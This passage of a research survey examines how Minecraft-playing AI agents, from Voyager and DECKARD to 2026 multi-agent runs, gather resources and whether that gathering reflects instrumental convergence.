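*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) is a harder test of generalization because Google DeepMind kept Minecraft out of the agent's game training. The team trained a small Gemini model on recordings from other games and research environments, and then with reinforcement learning. They tested it on 50 combat, harvest and tech tree tasks from MineDojo. It succeeded at least sometimes on 26 of them, while its predecessor succeeded only at harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. People who had played other video games but never Minecraft succeeded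 about 19 percent of the time on a sample of 16 tasks.

SIMA 2 harvested logs, cobblestone and coal in MineDojo tasks. A player needs a pickaxe to collect cobblestone and coal, but MineDojo's harvest tasks often supply the right tool. Success on them therefore doesn't show whether the agent made its own pickaxe, which would be evidence of unprompted preparation.

SIMA 2's training also emphasized short instructions. The developers cut most of their recordings into segments with one instruction each, and some tests on the training games lasted only three seconds. They also discouraged the agent from continuing after it finished a task. Some training examples showed it standing still afterward, and some tests limited how many more actions it could take. When SIMA 2 later practiced on its own in another game, a Gemini model scored its attempts and marked it down for unnecessary actions. If SIMA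 2 collects no more than it needs, this training could explain why, just as milestone rewards can explain why other agents collect so much.

For a longer task, the researchers had a larger model, Gemini Pro, send SIMA 2 written instructions based on recent video. They gave the pair a diagram showing how to build a campfire, and the agent reported that it needed "some wood and stone first" and went to get them. The gathering was instrumental, because the combined system then used the materials to build the fire. But the diagram listed the materials and Gemini Pro turned it into steps, while SIMA 2 itself carried out one instruction at a time.

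Minecraft agents often divide the work this way too, with a language model deciding what to get next and either a learned policy or a handwritten tool finding it. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much success depends on finding the resources. Language models directed a player who started with nothing and was supposed to work toward opening a portal to the End, the dragon's home. Three mid-sized models got a diamond in 76 to 94 percent of runs when their tools could locate ore through solid rock, but in only 32 to 40 percent when the tools were limited to what the player had seen. When ore was easy to find, the models usually completed all the intermediate gathering without a person or a curriculum to prompt each step.

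## Language-model knowledge as the source of Voyager's acquisitions

Language models can direct this kind of gathering because they already contain a great deal of knowledge about Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *Voyager*, an agent that relies on this knowledge in OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers neither trained GPT-4 on the game nor gave it a reward, so milestone rewards and copied key presses can't explain what Voyager collects. The remaining explanations are the wording of its prompts, GPT-4's knowledge of the game, and planning from the goal.

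### How Voyager plays

Voyager repeats the same cycle until its budget runs out:

1. The automatic curriculum, a GPT-4 prompt, describes the player's situation and lists the tasks completed and failed so far. GPT-4 answers with the next task.
2. GPT-4 writes a short JavaScript program for the task, using Mineflayer and some helper functions.
3. Software runs the program in the game and returns any messages and errors.
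4. In a separate query, GPT-4 judges from the player's inventory and surroundings whether the task succeeded. If not, it suggests a correction, and the program gets another round.
5. A successful program goes into the skill library, from which GPT-4 can reuse it later. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

Helper functions handle much of the gathering and crafting. One line of code can find, reach and collect three logs within 32 blocks. Yi and colleagues note that such tools select targets using the game's own data, so the player doesn't need to have seen the targets. If a crafting attempt fails, the helper reports what is missing, for example "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". GPT-4 therefore doesn't have to remember every recipe correctly, because it can try to craft the item and then collect whatever was missing.

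The researchers also told GPT-4 to write programs that check for the required items and collect any that are missing. In the skill library, for example, the program for making planks mines a log only if the player has none, and the one for smelting iron makes a furnace only if there isn't one in the inventory. This gathering is literally instrumental, since the programs skip it when the player already has the material, but the researchers asked for programs that work this way.

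Little in Voyager's setup discourages collecting more than a task requires. The self-check instructions count "exceeding the task requirements" as success and include an example in which a player who needed three logs has four. The player also keeps the whole inventory after dying, which removes the usual risk of losing a large stock.

### What the curriculum prompt asks for

The stated aim in the curriculum prompt is to "discover as many diverse things as possible", accomplish many diverse tasks and become the best Minecraft player in the world. An agent could pursue this by visiting caves and oceans, but the rest of the prompt steers it toward items:

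| Instruction to GPT-4 | Effect on gathering |
|---|---|
| Use task formats such as mine, craft, smelt, kill, cook or equip | Most tasks produce an item or require one |
| Look for rare resources and upgrade tools with better materials | Points the agent up the tech tree |
| Avoid building, placing, planting and trading | Rules out many goals other than getting items |
| Don't build or dig a shelter, even at night | Removes a common use for wood and stone |
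| Repeat a task only if harder tasks need more resources | Discourages stockpiling |
| Sample answer: the inventory is empty, so obtain a wood log | Supplies the usual first step |

*VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends the agent, likewise describes the curriculum prompt as focused on collecting resources "from wooden to diamond".

GPT-4 received only text in these experiments, and the researchers wanted tasks that GPT-4 could check from the player's status. Benchmark designers favor item goals for the same reason, but in Voyager this preference shapes the goals the agent sets for itself.

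At the start, GPT-4's prompt contains very little that would suggest anything other than basic gathering. It lists only the player's position, equipment, nearby blocks and a shortened inventory limited to logs, planks, sticks, crafting tables, furnaces, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords and axes. Wang and colleagues add nearby creatures after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, the biome after ten, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen. A human player who starts next to a pig might hunt it first, but GPT-4's prompt doesn't include the pig until five tasks are complete.

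The prompt therefore gives the direction and the first step, but not a full list of later steps. GPT-4 had to supply most of the steps between a log and a diamond from its existing knowledge, with help from the error messages.

### What Voyager collected

Voyager obtained an average of 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations, or rounds of querying the model. Wang and colleagues compared it with three general-purpose designs for language agents, which they adapted to Minecraft and told to "explore the world and get as many items as possible". They ran each design three times. The table shows the average number of iterations needed to make the first tool of each material, along with item counts from the published lists.

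| | Different items | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run) |
| AutoGPT | 19 | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Reflexion | 5 | never | never | never | never |
| ReAct | 3 | never | never | never | never |

(The lists show tools in only two of AutoGPT's three runs, although the paper credits all three with iron tools.)

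The other agents had an even more direct instruction to obtain items than Voyager did, yet ReAct got a log in only one of its three runs. Its other items included dirt, sand, bamboo and a rabbit. Knowledge of the game and an instruction to obtain items were evidently not enough to get an agent started on the tech tree. The agent also needed a way to turn the broad aim into a sequence of tasks it could manage.

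All three Voyager runs produced a full set of iron armor, which takes 24 ingots, eight times as many as an iron pickaxe. They also produced a lightning rod, a lily pad, a spyglass and green dye, among other things. Only one run found a diamond. The goal was variety, so each new item, including the first log, was part of the goal. If the goal had been a diamond, most of these items would have been excess acquisition. Voyager's main experiment is therefore a poor test of convergence, and DreamerV3's reward for the first log creates the same problem. The item lists also record kinds and not quantities, so they can't show whether Voyager stockpiled anything.

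A second experiment is more informative because it gave Voyager specific goals. The researchers emptied its inventory, put it in a new world and asked for a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava or a compass. GPT-4 first broke each goal into subgoals. With its skill library from earlier play, Voyager obtained each item in all three attempts, taking 18 to 21 iterations on average. Even without the library, it succeeded in eleven of twelve attempts and took only 26 to 36 iterations.

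In open-ended play, by contrast, the one run that made a diamond tool took 102 iterations. Voyager reached distant items much sooner when someone asked for them, so what it gathers depends partly on its goal. But all four goals require iron, and therefore wood, so none of them could show whether Voyager leaves trees alone when it doesn't need wood.

### What the ablations show

Wang and colleagues also ran ablation experiments, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time. Replacing the curriculum had the largest effect. When they chose each task at random from 101 items that Voyager had previously obtained, the number of items it discovered fell by 93 percent, to about four.

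The ablation shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal. It also shows that the part of Voyager that writes programs evidently didn't work backward reliably from its current task within the four rounds allowed. Most items on such a list require wood, so working backward would have led it to gather wood repeatedly and make steady progress. It did well in the experiment with specific goals, where GPT-4 could first break the goal into subgoals. Voyager's tool progression therefore depends on a separate planning step. The ablation can't show whether GPT-4 recalls the order of that plan from guides or works it out from individual recipes.

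A handwritten curriculum also led to fewer discoveries. Its ten tasks started with three logs and continued through 11 cobblestone and three iron ore to one diamond, which are the quantities needed on a minimal route. An agent following a minimal route to one item will find fewer kinds of items than one told to look for variety, so this result is weak evidence about where the progression comes from.

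Without its skill library, Voyager made wooden tools after 7 iterations and stone tools after 9, about as quickly as with the library. It needed 29 iterations to make iron tools and never made a diamond tool. The early steps therefore come from GPT-4, the prompts and the helper functions rather than from anything Voyager learned in the game. Experience starts to matter in the later steps.

Removing the self-check also reduced discoveries, by 73 percent. Without it, Voyager has no signal for when to retry a task and when to move on, so the drop is evidence about persistence and not about why Voyager gathered wood first.

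Voyager obtained less than a fifth as many items when the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 for writing programs. GPT-4 still chose the tasks and checked the results, so the experiment shows that GPT-4's guidance is of limited use when the model writing the programs is weak at coding. Testing whether Voyager needs GPT-4's superior knowledge of Minecraft would require replacing the model that runs the curriculum.

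*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of many video games, compared different language models. o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each crafted six of eight target items, including a diamond pickaxe. The small model Minitron-8B sometimes wrote working code to mine wood but never made a crafting table, so a model that can gather wood may still lack a workable plan for using it.

None of Voyager's ablations changed the wording of the curriculum prompt. Another ablation could have removed the sample answer about the log, or the advice to upgrade tools, to test whether GPT-4 still started with wood. It very probably would have, since many guides start that way, but the experiment would show how much of the later progression depends on the advice.

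### DECKARD and a guessed recipe graph

DECKARD, published a few months before Voyager, keeps the language model's knowledge separate from the agent's own experience. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) asked Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model, for the recipes and tool requirements of 391 Minecraft items. Its answers formed a graph of what each item depends on, which the agent treated as guesses to test.

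In its "dream" phase, the agent picks an item that is just beyond those it has already obtained, according to the graph. If the agent has a target, such as a stone pickaxe, it considers only items on the predicted route to that target. In the "wake" phase, it follows the known steps and tries to get the new item. When it succeeds, it corrects the graph to match what happened. If it keeps failing, it starts exploring more widely.

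Codex named the right ingredients for 66 percent of the items, and the right quantities as well for 55 percent. For the 37 items in the tool tree, the figures were 81 and 69 percent. Codex also wrongly predicted that players can pick up glass without tools or crafting, but the agent discovered the error and learned to make glass from sand.

Even this flawed knowledge saved a great deal of time:

| Learning to make a stone pickaxe | With Codex's graph | Without it |
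|---|---|---|
| Steps of play | 2.6 million | 32 million |
| Collectable items it learned to gather | only those it needed, such as logs and cobblestone | 15 on average |

The agent eventually reached the same success rates with and without the language model. It could thus find the route by exploration, because the game allows few others, and the language model mainly helped it do so faster. But both versions started with the human habit of chopping trees, because Nottingham and colleagues built the agent on VPT, which already had that habit.

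The more surprising result is in the second row of the table, where knowing the recipes made the agent gather less. The agent without the graph had to learn to collect many kinds of items because it didn't know which would be useful.

Wrong knowledge can also cause excess acquisition. Codex most often got the quantity of an ingredient wrong, and Nottingham and colleagues report that the agent often ended up with a surplus. In another test, they deliberately added dependencies to a correct graph or removed them from it. The false additions were always sand, so an agent following the graph would set out to collect sand it didn't need. Its gathering would still be instrumental, because it would be acting on a mistaken belief about what its goal required. Even with many such errors in the graph, the agent learned to make a stone pickaxe faster than the agent without a graph.

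### Hidden actions and altered recipes in ADAM

Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, tried to keep the language model from relying on prior knowledge. They replaced the names of their agent's actions, such as "gatherWoodLog", with letters, so ADAM had to find out by experiment what each action did.

ADAM starts with all the items it has encountered so far, performs an unknown action several times, and records which items disappear from the inventory and which appear. A language model then predicts which items the action requires. ADAM tests the prediction by removing each of these items in turn and trying the action again. For example, if the model predicts that making planks requires a log and a crafting table, ADAM finds that the action fails without the log but still works without the table, so it drops the table from the recipe.

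An agent can discover a dependency this way, but ADAM did not discover its first step, because gathering a log was the only action available at the start. Other actions became available as it acquired new items. The model's input also still included the items' names, so it could use prior knowledge of logs and planks to interpret the records.

Yu and Lu then changed the game's recipes and ran ADAM and Voyager with the same language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the average number of steps to obtain each item and the number of successful runs out of three. Each run had a limit of 200 steps.

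| | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, normal recipes | 8 (3) | 10 (3) | 27 (3) | 113 (2) |
| Voyager, altered recipes | 95 (2) | 152 (2) | never | never |
| ADAM, normal recipes | 23 (3) | 33 (3) | 53 (3) | 68 (3) |
| ADAM, altered recipes | 28 (3) | 52 (3) | 94 (3) | 109 (2) |

With altered recipes, Voyager took about twelve times as long to make a wooden tool, while ADAM took only about a fifth longer. This suggests that GPT-4's memory of the recipes accounts for most of Voyager's early speed in making simple tools in the normal game.

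Yu and Lu kept Voyager's original error messages about missing ingredients, and acknowledge that these may not have matched the altered recipes. Voyager could therefore have been getting the wrong ingredients from both GPT-4's memory and its own tools, so its results do not show that it was simply too rigid to learn the new rules. A human player given the same wrong information might also have trouble. The exact figures are uncertain too, because there were three runs per condition.

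A further test supports this reading. Yu and Lu gave various language models ADAM's records and counted how often the process ended with the correct requirements:

| Model | Normal recipes | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained further on Minecraft recipes | 27 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained further on Minecraft recipes | 5 | 0 |

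Extra training on recipes helped the larger Llama model in the normal game but not in the altered one. GPT-4 Turbo got everything right in both, so it could set aside what it remembered when given clear evidence. Voyager used the same model in the altered game, which suggests that Voyager's trouble came at least partly from how it received information.

### When the model has to correct itself

Smaller models are worse at discarding a memorized recipe. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes XENON, an agent built around Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. As in DECKARD, the model first predicts what each item requires. XENON then learns only from whether its attempts succeed or fail, without messages about missing ingredients.

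If every available action (mining, crafting and smelting) has repeatedly failed for an item, XENON treats the recipe as wrong. An ordinary program, rather than the language model, then revises the recipe by borrowing ingredients from similarly named items the agent has already obtained.

Lee and colleagues tested this in a text version of Minecraft in which the agent carries out every action perfectly, so that failures could come only from wrong knowledge. They altered the required items and measured the share of 67 recipes the agent had right after 3,000 steps:

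| How the agent corrected its recipes | Normal rules | Most heavily altered requirements |
|---|---|---|
| XENON's program | 97% | 97% |
| The language model, prompted to correct itself | 57% | 30% |
| No correction | 53% | 13% |

All three versions used XENON's method to correct their choice of action. The self-correcting model did better than the version with no recipe correction, but it still had most of the altered recipes wrong. When it also had to correct its own actions, Lee and colleagues found no significant advantage over an adapted version of DECKARD. Their examples show the model repeating the same mistakes after feedback. It was a small model even by the standards of 2025, and it was told only that an attempt had failed. GPT-4 Turbo's results with ADAM's much richer records show that repeating mistakes after feedback is not a general property of language models.

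When XENON can't work out what an item requires, it collects more of every ingredient it suspects with each revision. After more than three revisions, it assumes that the item requires eight of every resource it has ever used in crafting. Lee and colleagues' adapted version of ADAM makes a similar assumption about all new items. That version learned about 60 percent of the recipes with Mineflayer, but only about 10 percent when STEVE-1 did the gathering, because STEVE-1 couldn't collect that many resources.

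It is sensible for an agent that doesn't know the recipes to gather a little of everything. This resembles the broad resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, and the agent does it less as it learns the recipes. DECKARD shows the same pattern, gathering 15 kinds of material without the graph and only a few with it. In these agents, uncertainty about the rules causes more indiscriminate gathering than the goal does.

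### Knowledge is not the only obstacle

Language models have improved greatly since Codex, and their knowledge of ordinary recipes now seems to be less of a limit. In *MineEvolve*, an agent records why each step failed and turns the records into "skills" to reuse and "remedies" to apply when something goes wrong. For example, if it can't craft a tool because it has no crafting table, it adds getting one to the rest of its plan.

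The agent's overall success rate varied little across five language models, from 48 percent with GLM-4.7 to 55 percent with GPT-5.5, with STEVE-1 carrying out the instructions in every case. More detailed feedback made a bigger difference. On the harder tasks, one model succeeded 37 percent of the time with records of what went wrong, and 27 percent when it learned only whether each step had succeeded. *MineEvolve* attributes many failures to problems during play, such as blocked paths and missing tools, rather than to misunderstanding the goal. These experiments used the real recipes, so they can't show whether the agent recalled a recipe or discovered it, but they do show it going back for a prerequisite when it finds it needs one.

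In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to remove tasks that depend on knowledge specific to Minecraft. They had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether a player could do each of 3,382 short tasks with general knowledge of the world, and kept the 1,497 that passed. They then combined some of these into longer tasks with unstated prerequisites, such as preparing a tool before mining a block.

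Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78 percent of the single-step tasks but only 24 percent of those with two to four steps. Longer tasks offer more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the drop. If the model had succeeded at each step 78 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would have completed about half of the longer tasks. Ju and colleagues found that models were usually better at recognizing their surroundings than at deciding what to do next. Newer models may well do better, but the result suggests that agents that seem to plan excellently when working toward a diamond may do so partly because they have read about how to get one.

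Hiding item names is a more direct way to withhold knowledge, but it is easy to get wrong. *Lomekwi* (2026), a tool-discovery test set outside Minecraft, gives its items new labels in every episode. When the labels resembled words, one of Anthropic's Opus models made up a fantasy game around them, with hints and objects that didn't exist. It solved 24 of 40 episodes, but largely by brute force. With labels that were hard to keep track of, it lost count of what it was holding and solved none. Single letters worked best. A Minecraft test that renamed logs and planks would face the same problem, since an evocative name could lead the model to invent false recipes.

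*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) hides even more by scrambling the names of commands, their inputs and outputs, and the words for success and failure, so an agent has to try each command to learn what it does. Agents in this test often searched exhaustively even when the map they had built pointed to the next step. An agent may therefore discover dependencies without using them to plan.

### A script or ordinary reasoning

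One interpretation of these results is that language models gather resources by repeating advice from their training data, in Voyager's case the guides GPT-4 learned from. Voyager's fast start without a skill library, its slow start with altered recipes, and the sample answer telling it to obtain a log are all consistent with this.

On the other view, means-end reasoning normally consists of applying known facts to a goal. A player who looks up the recipe for a compass and then goes to find iron and redstone has discovered nothing about Minecraft, but is still gathering them for a reason. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments require only that an agent pursue a resource because it is useful, not that the agent discover this usefulness for itself.

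The second view better describes what instrumental behavior is, and some of the evidence supports it. Voyager reached specific items much faster when asked for them, and DECKARD used its recipes to ignore materials that its target didn't require. GPT-4 also doesn't seem to be reading from a fixed list. Voyager's curriculum sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game at the time. The model had apparently extended the pattern of stone, iron and golden swords to copper.

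The failures with altered recipes don't show whether an agent is planning or following a script, because an agent that plans perfectly from a wrong recipe will also collect the wrong things. The two behave differently only once the agent has reliable evidence that the recipe has changed, when a planner should stop collecting the old ingredient. The scores in these experiments count the items that agents obtained and the recipes they learned, so we can't tell from them how many useless logs an agent chopped after the rules changed.

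The best-supported account so far is that recalled knowledge supplies the recipes and much of the usual order, and the model selects from them according to its goal. In Voyager's open-ended play, however, the researchers had already made collecting items the goal, so its long list of acquisitions is weak evidence that it would gather the same things for other purposes.

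## What language agents of 2026 gather under one broad goal

In October 2026, two groups published experiments with broad goals. In one, four agents had to kill the Ender dragon, and in the other, fifty agents had to build a civilization. Unlike Voyager's goal, neither consisted of collecting items. The agents received no list of steps and no reward for materials, so they had to decide what to gather using the Minecraft knowledge in their underlying models.

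### Killing the dragon

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes the first of these runs, at Google DeepMind. Four copies of Gemini 4 Argon each controlled a player in a new, randomly generated survival world on Easy difficulty. They were told in a single paragraph to defeat the dragon by any means allowed by the rules of survival mode, and to decide for themselves how to share the work. Their general instructions, which were the same for every environment, included checking the result of each action and keeping notes in a shared memory. Neither the paragraph nor the general instructions gave advice on how to play.

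Like Voyager, the agents played by writing JavaScript programs for Mineflayer. They had a standard pathfinding plugin, but no other helper functions, sample tasks or curriculum. Mineflayer also gave them data on nearby blocks hidden behind solid rock.

Faldor and colleagues divide the route from bare hands to the dragon into thirteen steps. The table shows when the team first reached the main ones:

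| Step | Hours and minutes into the run |
|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0:06 |
| Iron tools and a bucket | 0:14 |
| Flint and steel, for lighting fires | 1:04 |
| Portal to the Nether | 1:42 |
| Nether fortress | 2:57 |
| Ender pearls | 3:06 |
| Blaze rods | 4:17 |
| Eyes of Ender | 10:43 |
| Stronghold | 13:17 |
| The End | 13:33 |
| All ten healing crystals destroyed | 26:34 |
| Dragon defeated | 27:14 |

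The team had iron tools less than one percent of the way through the run and spent half its time in the End, where the dragon lives. By the time it won, it had written 2,783 programs and its players had died 605 times.

### What the dragon required

The players needed wood and stone mainly to get iron, and iron mainly to reach the Nether. The only ordinary way into the End is a portal in an underground stronghold. Its twelve slots each take an Eye of Ender, though a few may already be filled. Making an eye takes an ender pearl and blaze powder. The powder comes from blazes, which live in the Nether, and getting there requires a second portal made of at least ten blocks of obsidian.

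Without lucky finds, a player needs about ten obsidian, twelve pearls, six blaze rods (each makes two portions of powder) and four iron ingots. Three of the ingots make a bucket, which the player uses to pour water over lava and create obsidian. The fourth goes into the flint and steel that lights the portal. The human speedrun record for a random world is under seven minutes, so a very skilled and lucky player can collect everything the goal requires in less than that.

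The team's stock of the rarer materials stayed close to these amounts. Five and a half hours into the run, the team's shared chest held 15 pearls, three more than the portal can take. The spares were sensible because players find a stronghold by throwing an eye and watching where it flies, and a thrown eye has a one in five chance of breaking. One agent, janesick, later threw two eyes. Janesick also burned to death on the way back from the Nether while carrying 12 blaze powder, exactly enough for 12 eyes.

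A raw count of items would be misleading because of losses like this one. On average, each player died about once every eleven minutes and dropped whatever it was carrying. The team needed more than six hours to turn its first blaze rods into eyes, partly because janesick died and partly because a monster's fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items. If the team collected 20 or 30 rods in that time, most of them may have replaced lost ones.

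The deaths also explain why the team collected beds. A player who dies reappears at its bed, which saves a long walk. On Easy difficulty hunger can't kill a player, but players recover health only when their hunger bar is nearly full, so the agents' bread was useful for fighting.

Diamonds are harder to classify. An agent called bulicame went underground to look for some in the first 15 minutes, and the team had them within two hours. The goal doesn't strictly require diamonds, and another agent, auratian, had found 55 blocks of lava in a village, more than enough to make a portal on the spot. But janesick placed the portal's last block of obsidian, which suggests that the team had mined at least some of it, and that takes a diamond pickaxe. So the diamonds were probably preparation, though for a route that took more work than using the lava would have. Most guides to the game also recommend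 going for diamonds straight after iron, so the agents may have been following a remembered order at this stage.

### Dirt instead of a pickaxe

In the End, the agents fought the dragon for hours, but ten crystals on top of tall obsidian pillars kept restoring its health. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed this out and worked out that the agents could reach the crystals without a pickaxe. They could climb by stacking dirt beside each pillar, punch the crystal, and dig back down by hand. They destroyed all ten in just under five hours, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

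This is the best evidence in the run that the team's gathering tracked its goal. The agents dropped the pickaxe from their plan once they saw that they could do without it, whereas agents working through a fixed order of tools would have gone back for more pickaxes. They still had to bring dirt from elsewhere, because the ground in the End is a stone that only a pickaxe can collect. Dirt was the easiest suitable material to get, and a player who digs back down a pillar recovers it for the next one.

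Gemini may have recalled the trick, since players have climbed on stacked dirt for as long as the game has existed. But guides to the dragon also tell players to destroy the crystals first, and the agents spent more than seven hours in the End before they acted on that advice. If they had been repeating a guide from memory, they should have done so much sooner. Faldor and colleagues say that the model "knows a great deal about Minecraft" and that the run tests whether it can turn this knowledge into working programs.

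The agents were also willing to give up their possessions. When the dragon got stuck, they had to leave the End to make the game reset it, and the quickest way out was to jump into the void below the island and die. All four jumped within a six-minute span, seventeen and a half hours into the run, and permanently lost anything they were carrying. After so many deaths they may have had little left to lose, but agents with a strong tendency to hold on to things would have looked for another exit.

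After the team won, the session continued for about a day, in a world with plenty left to collect. The players ran only 56 programs in that time, or two or three an hour, compared with about 100 an hour before. They can't have gathered much unless some of those programs ran for a very long time. This counts against a standing tendency to acquire resources, although a coding agent that has learned to stop when it finishes a task would have become less active after any task.

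### Fifty agents and ninety seconds of chopping

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes Civ50, an experiment that the start-up investor ran with Olam Labs, which builds test environments for groups of agents. The two companies put 50 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into a survival world for three hours with the goal "Build a thriving civilization," which, unlike killing the dragon, has no clear end point. The agents could send one another private messages, look one another up in a directory, and share files on a common machine. They controlled their players with tools built on Mineflayer.

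Within 90 seconds, the agents had cut down almost every tree within reach of the starting point. Y Combinator calls them "specifically fixated" on doing this. None had yet written a plan for the colony, so they were probably all making the same familiar first move.

The number of agents could explain the rush for wood, though it may look like hoarding. Each agent needed three logs for a crafting table and pickaxes up to iron, so the colony of fifty needed 150. An ordinary oak has about five logs, so meeting that need alone would clear about 30 trees. But breaking a log by hand takes about three seconds, so in 90 seconds the agents could have taken up to 30 logs each, or 1,500 in total, ten times what their tools required. Whether the rush was excessive therefore depends on how many trees there were.

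The agents could also have used less wood by sharing. Any number of players can use one crafting table, and each extra table takes another log. A wooden chest takes two logs, and there were soon at least three storage sites. An agent called Ada told the others to avoid "redundant new storage", so the colony had probably already built more than it could use. These duplicates are the clearest excess acquisition in the early part of the run. They could arise without any agent being greedy, because an agent that didn't know what the other 49 were making could reasonably want its own table and chest.

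In a group, whether an item is excess also depends on whose needs are counted. According to Ada's notes, an agent called Tove delivered 29 logs to a shared chest. This was nearly ten times what Tove needed for its own tools, but others in the colony could use the wood.

### From wood to food

Ada was first in the directory, and the others began asking it for approval. It became the colony's leader in practice and wrote plans for everyone on the shared machine. Y Combinator published an early settlement plan, with updates from the night, and a food memo from after the third night. Together they show what the colony wanted from each resource and how that changed:

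| Resource | Settlement plan | Food memo |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Replant saplings; look for trees farther away | Replant |
| Stone | Build a shelter | Stop optional large-scale digging and building |
| Iron | Make a bucket to water the farm | Make no more buckets |
| Wheat | Plant more by the river; leave unripe plants alone | Harvest only ripe plants, replant at once, bake bread |
| Fish | Not mentioned | Cook the catch and hand it out by reservation |

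In the settlement plan, iron is for making a bucket to water the farm, which provides food. Once there were buckets, the memo told agents not to make any more. Neither document mentions diamonds, which would probably be among the priorities if the agents were simply climbing the tech tree.

The rules about wood are weaker evidence. An agent that wanted as much wood as possible would also replant saplings, because that produces more wood later. The shortage was also local. Ada's plan lists a forest about 174 blocks east of the main storage site, roughly 40 seconds away on foot over open ground. The plan was meant to stop fifty players from competing for the same few trees, and anyone could still gather wood farther away.

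Night made such trips dangerous. The agents died 34 times during the run, including 22 times in the first 20 minutes. An agent called Rafe was mining coal when a zombie chased and killed it. Another, Vera, was lighting a quarry with torches when it killed a skeleton, which dropped a bone. Vera had not set out to collect bones, but it turned this one into fertilizer for the colony and took it to the farm, where a spider killed the agent.

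After that night the agents became much more cautious and abandoned many of their larger projects. Food was also running short. Ada's first plan lists six wheat plants, and a loaf takes three wheat, so one harvest would have made two loaves for fifty players. An agent called Ines kept a ration list and approved individual meals. Just over an hour into the run, an agent named Lorcan had a hunger bar of 3 out of 20. Ines let it take one cooked cod from a chest on the condition that it avoid "optional mining" afterward.

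That condition makes sense under the game's rules, because digging and fighting use up food. Each block of stone the colony dug but didn't need made its food shortage slightly worse. Ada, the colony's leader, wrote in a memo that the digging was stopping because the workforce was hungry, and called the digging optional, so the leader had already judged that the goal didn't require it. An agent that gathered for its own sake would have had no reason to separate optional digging from necessary digging. This is good evidence that agents in Civ50 adjusted their gathering to account for the food it used, at least after the first hour.

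All this caution may not have served the goal. Y Combinator points out that players who died in this world lost only the gear they dropped. They also came back with a full hunger bar, so dying would have been a quick way for a starving agent with an empty inventory to refill it. The Gemini agents jumped into the void when it suited them, while the Civ50 agents sat in lit shelters and rationed fish. The Gemini agents died about 25 times as often per hour of play, though some of that difference comes from where they played, since the Nether and the End are far more dangerous than a farm. The Civ50 agents may also have assumed that their citizens had to stay alive for the civilization to thrive.

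Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a similar retreat by a single agent. In a 141-hour test, the model spent hours farming potatoes after a creeper, a monster that explodes, blew it up. The farming could have been preparation for another attempt or a way of avoiding one. What the agent did with the potatoes might show which it was, though the size of the harvest wouldn't.

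### The earlier villages of Project Sid

In 2024, two years before Civ50, the start-up Altera ran Minecraft simulations with tens, hundreds and eventually a thousand language agents. Altera's *What is Project Sid?* lists democracy, social norms, hierarchies, trade and religion among the subjects the company wanted to study. *Project Sid* (2024), the paper on these simulations, reports that agents developed specialized roles without being assigned them, and followed and changed collective rules. Some farmed while others built or traded, according to BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*.

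According to Slashdot, Altera claimed in its launch video that its agents had collected 32 percent of all the items in Minecraft, five times more than anyone had reported for an individual agent. If the individual record was Voyager's 63 items, the agents collected about 315 kinds, which is consistent with 32 percent of the roughly 1,000 items in the game.

This figure is weak evidence of why the agents gathered. It combines what the whole population obtained, and a group of farmers, builders and traders will obtain more kinds of items than any one member, even if each collects only what its own work requires. For example, a farmer needs seeds and a hoe, while a builder needs stone and glass. A better measure of excess would be the number of items each agent held that had no use in its role.

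Trade complicates the count further, because an agent can want something only to give it away. In one of Altera's simulations, the most active trader was a priest who was bribing the other townspeople to convert to his religion. The goods were useful to him only as bribes, but they were still a means to an end. An observer who saw only his inventory might well have thought he was hoarding.

Altera's agents needed more help than those of 2026. Groups of them fell into endless loops of polite agreement or kept pursuing goals they could not reach, and the developers had to add mechanisms to break these cycles. An agent stuck on an unreachable goal may keep gathering resources for it long after they stop being useful, which looks just like a standing tendency to acquire resources. Civ50's agents also had difficulties, but their leader noticed the food shortage and changed the plan.

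### One bucket, two purposes

The dragon team and the Civ50 colony both made iron buckets early. A bucket helps turn lava into obsidian for a portal, and the colony wanted one to water its wheat. Both groups progressed from wood to stone to iron to make it. After that, the dragon team looked for ender pearls while the colony planted crops and fished. The idea of a convergent subgoal predicts this pattern, in which early gathering serves both goals and later gathering is specific to each.

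The match is only suggestive. The two runs used different models, worlds and numbers of players, and researchers chose both goals knowing that they would take a lot of material. Agents that always made a bucket, regardless of their goal, would have looked the same in the first 15 minutes. Later in each run, the agents adjusted what they gathered to their circumstances, as the dirt pillars and the halt to digging show, but this doesn't show what the same agents would have gathered for a different goal.

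Faldor and colleagues describe their first and only launch, and they acknowledge that it can't show how reliably the agents succeed. Repeating the run would help. They also mention two other dragon kills from 2026. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 high-level tools on Normal difficulty. In the other, a planner and a second model that selected its actions played a well-known speedrun world on Peaceful difficulty. Comparing the inventories from all three would show how much gathering varies between agents that share a goal. Testing for convergence would instead require giving the Gemini team a different goal in its original world, such as finding the nearest ocean.

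## What agents collect when the goal needs no materials

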